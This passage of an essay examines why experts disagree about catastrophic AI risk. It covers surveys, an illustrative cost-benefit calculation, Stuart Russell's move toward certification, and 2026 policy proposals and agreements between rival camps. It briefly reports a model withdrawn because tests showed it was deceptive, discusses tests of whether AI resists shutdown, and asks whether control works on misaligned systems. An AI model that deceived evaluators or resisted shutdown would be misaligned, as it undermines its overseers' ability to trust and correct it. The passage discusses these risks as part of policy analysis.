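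For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 78% (77% in his detailed results) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". However, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that human-level AI and beyond is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, assuming that everyone rated both statements. It is very easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned", so the 78% is only weak evidence of the common ground Russell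 was looking for.

Field also found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned. This is the same disagreement as the one about fetching coffee, and it divides experts who agree that catastrophic risks deserve attention.

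Field suggests that skeptics may not know the literature on AI safety, because only 21% of his sample knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. People who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Safety researchers, who know the terminology and are already concerned about the risks, made up about 9% of the sample and probably explain some of the correlation. Field then gave each participant one of four passages to read, including one by Russell. Participants liked Russell's best, but none of the passages clearly changed anyone's views. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a small effect.

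### Newer results

Studies from 2026 mostly report more alarm, but from narrower groups. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 people from industry, academia, government and the wider community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). According to MIT Sloan's summary, they judged catastrophic risks to be "far above standard tolerability thresholds". These were experts on AI risk, though, and people who specialize in a danger usually believe it is real. The risks also included people using AI to design bioweapons or hack systems, which could happen without anyone losing control of the AI.

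*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, is closer to the question that Alexander said really divided the camps. Of 25 leading researchers, 20 called the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk. This is quite a change from 2015, when Alexander thought few researchers understood how AI might speed up its own development, although the interviewers chose people partly for having published on the subject. The researchers still disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, also feared a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

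Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Slowing is a much milder demand than stopping, and a result like this depends heavily on who answers. But if it holds for the field, the joke is out of date, because its skeptics and believers wanted a little research and no interference, and many researchers now want some interference.

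### From a probability to a decision

People can agree about the risk but not about what to do, or the reverse, because the decision also depends on how much an action would reduce the risk and what it would cost. An action is worth its cost *C* if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the action removes, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

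The following figures are the author's illustration and don't come from a study. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, several years of world output. Suppose also that a research program costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk, while a worldwide halt to advanced AI costs $20 trillion in lost benefits and removes half of the risk.

| Action | Cost | Worth at *p* = 0.1% | Worth at *p* = 20% |
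|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 trillion |
| Worldwide halt | $20 trillion | $500 billion | $100 trillion |

A skeptic who puts the probability at 0.1% and a believer who puts it at 20% should both fund the research. Its value to the skeptic is 0.001 × 0.01 × $1,000 trillion, or ten times its cost. They should disagree about the halt, which is worth a fortieth of its cost to the skeptic and five times its cost to the believer. With these figures, the research is worth its cost at any probability above 0.01%, and the halt only above 4%. A skeptic whose estimate falls between those two probabilities can support the research and oppose the halt without being in denial. LeCun may be one of them, since Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability below 1%.

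The other terms matter as well. If some countries ignored the halt and it removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worth $10 trillion at *p* = 20%, which would not justify its cost even for the believer. There is some reason to doubt that *r* is large for any measure now available. In a study covered by Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts thought that mitigations could make the harms less severe but would leave their probability above 10%.

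Research can also fail the test. A skeptic might think that nobody can usefully study machines that don't exist yet, and that starting now would remove 0.01% of the risk rather than 1%. At *p* = 0.1%, the program would then be worth $100 million, a tenth of its cost. Many of Grace's respondents may have had this in mind when they called Russell's problem important but saw no special value in working on it today. Even if the program passes the test, the same billion dollars might do more good against pandemics, which was roughly Dihal's complaint.

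Accepting that the risk is nonzero therefore commits a skeptic to very little. It rules out only the claim that catastrophe is impossible and any argument that depends on that claim. But at a probability of one in a billion, the research program in the example is worth $10,000, which would pay a couple of bright people for a few weeks. To accept even Alexander's modest proposal, a skeptic has to think that the probability isn't tiny and that early work would reduce it. Most researchers in Grace's surveys seem to accept the first claim, but they are less sure about the second. Neither claim would commit them to supporting a halt. A believer who puts the risk at 20% and still opposes every costly precaution needs to explain why the precautions wouldn't work, or why they would cost more than the disaster they might prevent.

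## Whether the two sides can agree on what to do

Alexander's joke also includes a plan, which is to do a little preliminary research without panicking or imposing a ban. Hardly anyone now objects to the research, but the rejection of bans has not lasted. Russell himself now supports limits that the plan ruled out.

### Russell's doubts about limits in 2019

In chapter 6, Russell lists "You can't control research" among the deflections. He allows that researchers' fear of a ban might make sense if the only worry were the gorilla problem, which is whether people can keep their power alongside something more intelligent, as gorillas could not. Preventing superintelligent AI would require some constraint on research, but people who discuss the King Midas problem generally don't propose one. Russell compares them to engineers who worry about containment failures at nuclear plants and want more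 work on containment, not an end to nuclear physics.

He then gives an example of scientists who did control research. In the early 1970s, biologists began to fear that splicing genes from one organism into another could harm human health and the environment. After meetings at Asilomar, California, in 1973 and 1975, they adopted first a moratorium and then guidelines that matched precautions to each experiment's risk. Some experiments remained off limits. More than fifty countries later banned heritable changes to the human genome, and the fear that this would drive the research underground did not come true.

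Russell calls the lesson for AI "mixed". Editing inherited genes is an easily identifiable procedure that needs specialized equipment, and it belongs to a branch of medicine that governments already supervised closely. General-purpose AI has none of these features, and Russell wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a plausible form for a regulation to curtail research on it. He also objected that a ban would forgo the benefits of AI.

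### What he has asked for since

In March 2023, Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025, he and more than 1,000 other experts and public figures signed a statement on superintelligence, according to *The Professor's Paradox* (2025), an online profile. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

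In June 2026, Russell made a more specific proposal in a *Guardian* column, which AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarizes. He called for licensing that would require developers to meet minimum safety standards before they built and released a frontier system, and he wanted governments to act before a catastrophe forced them to.

Russell soon had to say how this differed from slowing down. In September, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), wrote in a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* ("Don't slow down, certify", 2026) describes the letter and Russell's reply. Amodei compared his plan to the safety car in Formula One, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. He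 wanted independent safety assessors inside the companies, common standards for leading developers in democracies, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. Musk supported the letter, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Russell thought the safety car was the wrong comparison, because safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and a government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. He likened Amodei's approach to Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests.

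Certification partly answers Russell's doubt from 2019. It gives regulation a definite form, and because developers must show that their systems are safe, officials need not decide in advance which research is too dangerous. But the comparison with aircraft makes certification look easier than it is. Aviation engineers know roughly what a wing has to withstand, whereas there is no agreed test for whether people will keep control of a superintelligent system. Until one exists, requiring a certificate would in effect ban such systems indefinitely.

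Russell may not expect such a test soon. The Information interviewed him in October 2026 and attributed a pessimistic view to him in its headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A week earlier, OpenAI had scrapped a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive, and Russell commented, "I think it's about time". He sounded more hopeful in chapter 7 of *Human Compatible*, where he tells readers who doubt the problem can be solved, "Yes, there is a solution." But he meant machines that people design from the start to be uncertain about human preferences. If people instead had to work out how to control a machine that was already highly intelligent, he adds, "we would be toast." Because companies have since built large neural networks whose workings nobody fully understands, he could have become more pessimistic without changing his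 theory.

### Did he abandon the common ground?

A skeptic could reasonably feel misled, because in 2019 Russell offered a truce that did not involve banning AI research, and six years later he signed a call for a prohibition. His language has also become less conciliatory. In February 2026 he warned that technology executives were playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*), which is hard to reconcile with his plea to end tribal name-calling.

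Russell may instead have kept his principles while the facts changed. At the 2018 workshop, he had already said he would ask developers to hold off on general-purpose agents if superintelligent AI were less than a decade away. He later told Pinker he expected early warnings, followed either by a solution or by strong restrictions. He asked first for a pause and then for safety rules, which resembles what the biologists did after Asilomar.

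This second reading is fairer to Russell, but the agreement still fails. A skeptic could accept the closing section of chapter 6 by giving up very little, perhaps some research money and a few bright colleagues, but accepting certification means letting a government keep a product off the market indefinitely.

Alexander's joke worked best when both camps thought they had plenty of time, and his own position has since changed too. In 2015 he told skeptics that the leaders of the AI risk movement didn't think human-level AI was close. In 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives within a few years.

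### The range of opinion in late 2026

Some people now want to go much further than Russell. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Euronews (2026) reported that the bill would permanently outlaw developing superintelligent AI in the United States and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison.

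The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. He would pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment were good enough to continue.

The main practical objection is enforcement. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel that month, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). How serious this objection is depends on what a government tries to stop. Training a frontier model takes a large data center full of specialized chips, which inspectors could find, much as the need for special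 equipment helps governments police the editing of inherited genes. A few people may be able to start work on a better algorithm with much less computing. Hodak's objection is therefore stronger against Christiano's pause than against the one Hendrycks wants.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and, like Russell, a Berkeley professor, thinks the whole discussion has gone wrong. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an October interview in the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) asked him about Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the danger of human extinction. Jordan called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it does great harm when it dominates the discussion. He also said that many of the worried young people at AI companies aren't really engineers, and that resigning lets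 them feel virtuous.

Russell had tried to answer the charge of science fiction two months earlier, in an August column described by the news aggregator AInauten. He pointed to an open letter signed by 1,367 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies. Like Alexander's 2015 list of eminent researchers, the letter shows that some people who understand the technology also fear a catastrophe. Neither the signatures nor Jordan's remarks about motives show whether that fear is justified.

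Some critics of both camps also take AI very seriously. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They meant "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, not that AI would matter little. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organization. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they believe people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, an AI system might find promising drugs quickly, but the drugs would still have to go through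 years of clinical trials.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics share the assumption that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. If that is true, slowing the technology looks like the main way to keep people safe. The three researchers accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they put more weight on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI systems that they expect to be widely available. As evidence that the obstacles are real, they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote in their first tests. These rejections are a good reason to doubt that AI could already do open-ended research unaided, but a weak basis for long-range planning because the agents are improving so quickly.

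Russell feared that the AI debate would split into supporters and opponents of the technology. The division is no longer that clear. The people who run the leading AI companies have asked for slower progress, and Russell has criticized them because he thinks slower progress isn't a safety standard. But the mutual distrust he described remains, as Jordan's account of young researchers and Russell's remark about Russian roulette show.

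### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when skeptics and believers argue patiently. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 experts whom it called "concerned". Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts, so that group was not a random sample of worried researchers.

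For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each then estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so complete that, for instance, the population would stay below one million for at least a million years.

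| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants said that the project's arguments hadn't caused their change in view. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had, they said, turned their attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

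Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they moved so little. Different expectations about the near future don't explain much either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether tests would show that AI could operate on its own and resist shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups began from different assumptions about how the world works. Skeptics tended to think that it changes slowly, while the concerned participants had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

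The results support Russell even more than the table suggests. Many skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. When the institute asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction and huge falls in population or well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. These skeptics clearly believed the problem was real. But their median for this century was only 0.12%, and at about that level, the worked example on probability and cost supports early research but not a worldwide halt.

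The project also gave some support to Russell's worry about tribes. In both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether a participant's own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This could reflect loyalty, but the institute thought it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

### An agreement between rivals

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams got further by leaving the probability of catastrophe aside. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, drafted a statement, and the two sides rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in November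 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had included a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on why it was hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*.

It contains eleven points of agreement, and on several of them the authors also explain where they part.

| Subject | What they agree on | Where they part |
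|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and things would not be normal if it came within a decade | Three authors of *AI 2027* give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it anytime soon |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much a high score reveals about real work |
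| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other methods of control will still work on superhuman AI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in capabilities or run into bottlenecks |

One forecast shared by the two sides already looks too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Agreement between opponents gives some protection against bias, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right.

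In their common program, the authors ask much more of AI companies than Alexander did in his joke. They would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to examine systems during and after training. They also want whistleblowers to have stronger protection and governments to have enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing. They would not let current AI systems control data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions, but they think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Their eleven points do not include a pause, a ban or a licensing system.

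The authors could leave these out because they were writing about the next few years, when their forecasts overlap. They disagree widely about what comes later. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side argues against six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can manage the risk through control without alignment. Audits and resilience might be enough if people can control a misaligned superintelligence, but otherwise audits would be useful mainly for working out when to stop.

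Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for agreement on goals instead. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argues that humanity will enjoy the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and if rival powers remain stable enough to make this possible. Sanders and Amodei could probably both accept these goals, but they would still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

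The two sides of the *AI 2027* dispute at least agree that AI learning to improve itself would be a warning sign, and both want governments to watch for it. A footnote to Asterisk's joint statement quotes the *AI as Normal Technology* side admitting that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology monitor how companies use advanced AI to do AI research. The bill attracted less attention than the proposed ban on superintelligence, but it is much closer to what the two sides have already agreed on.
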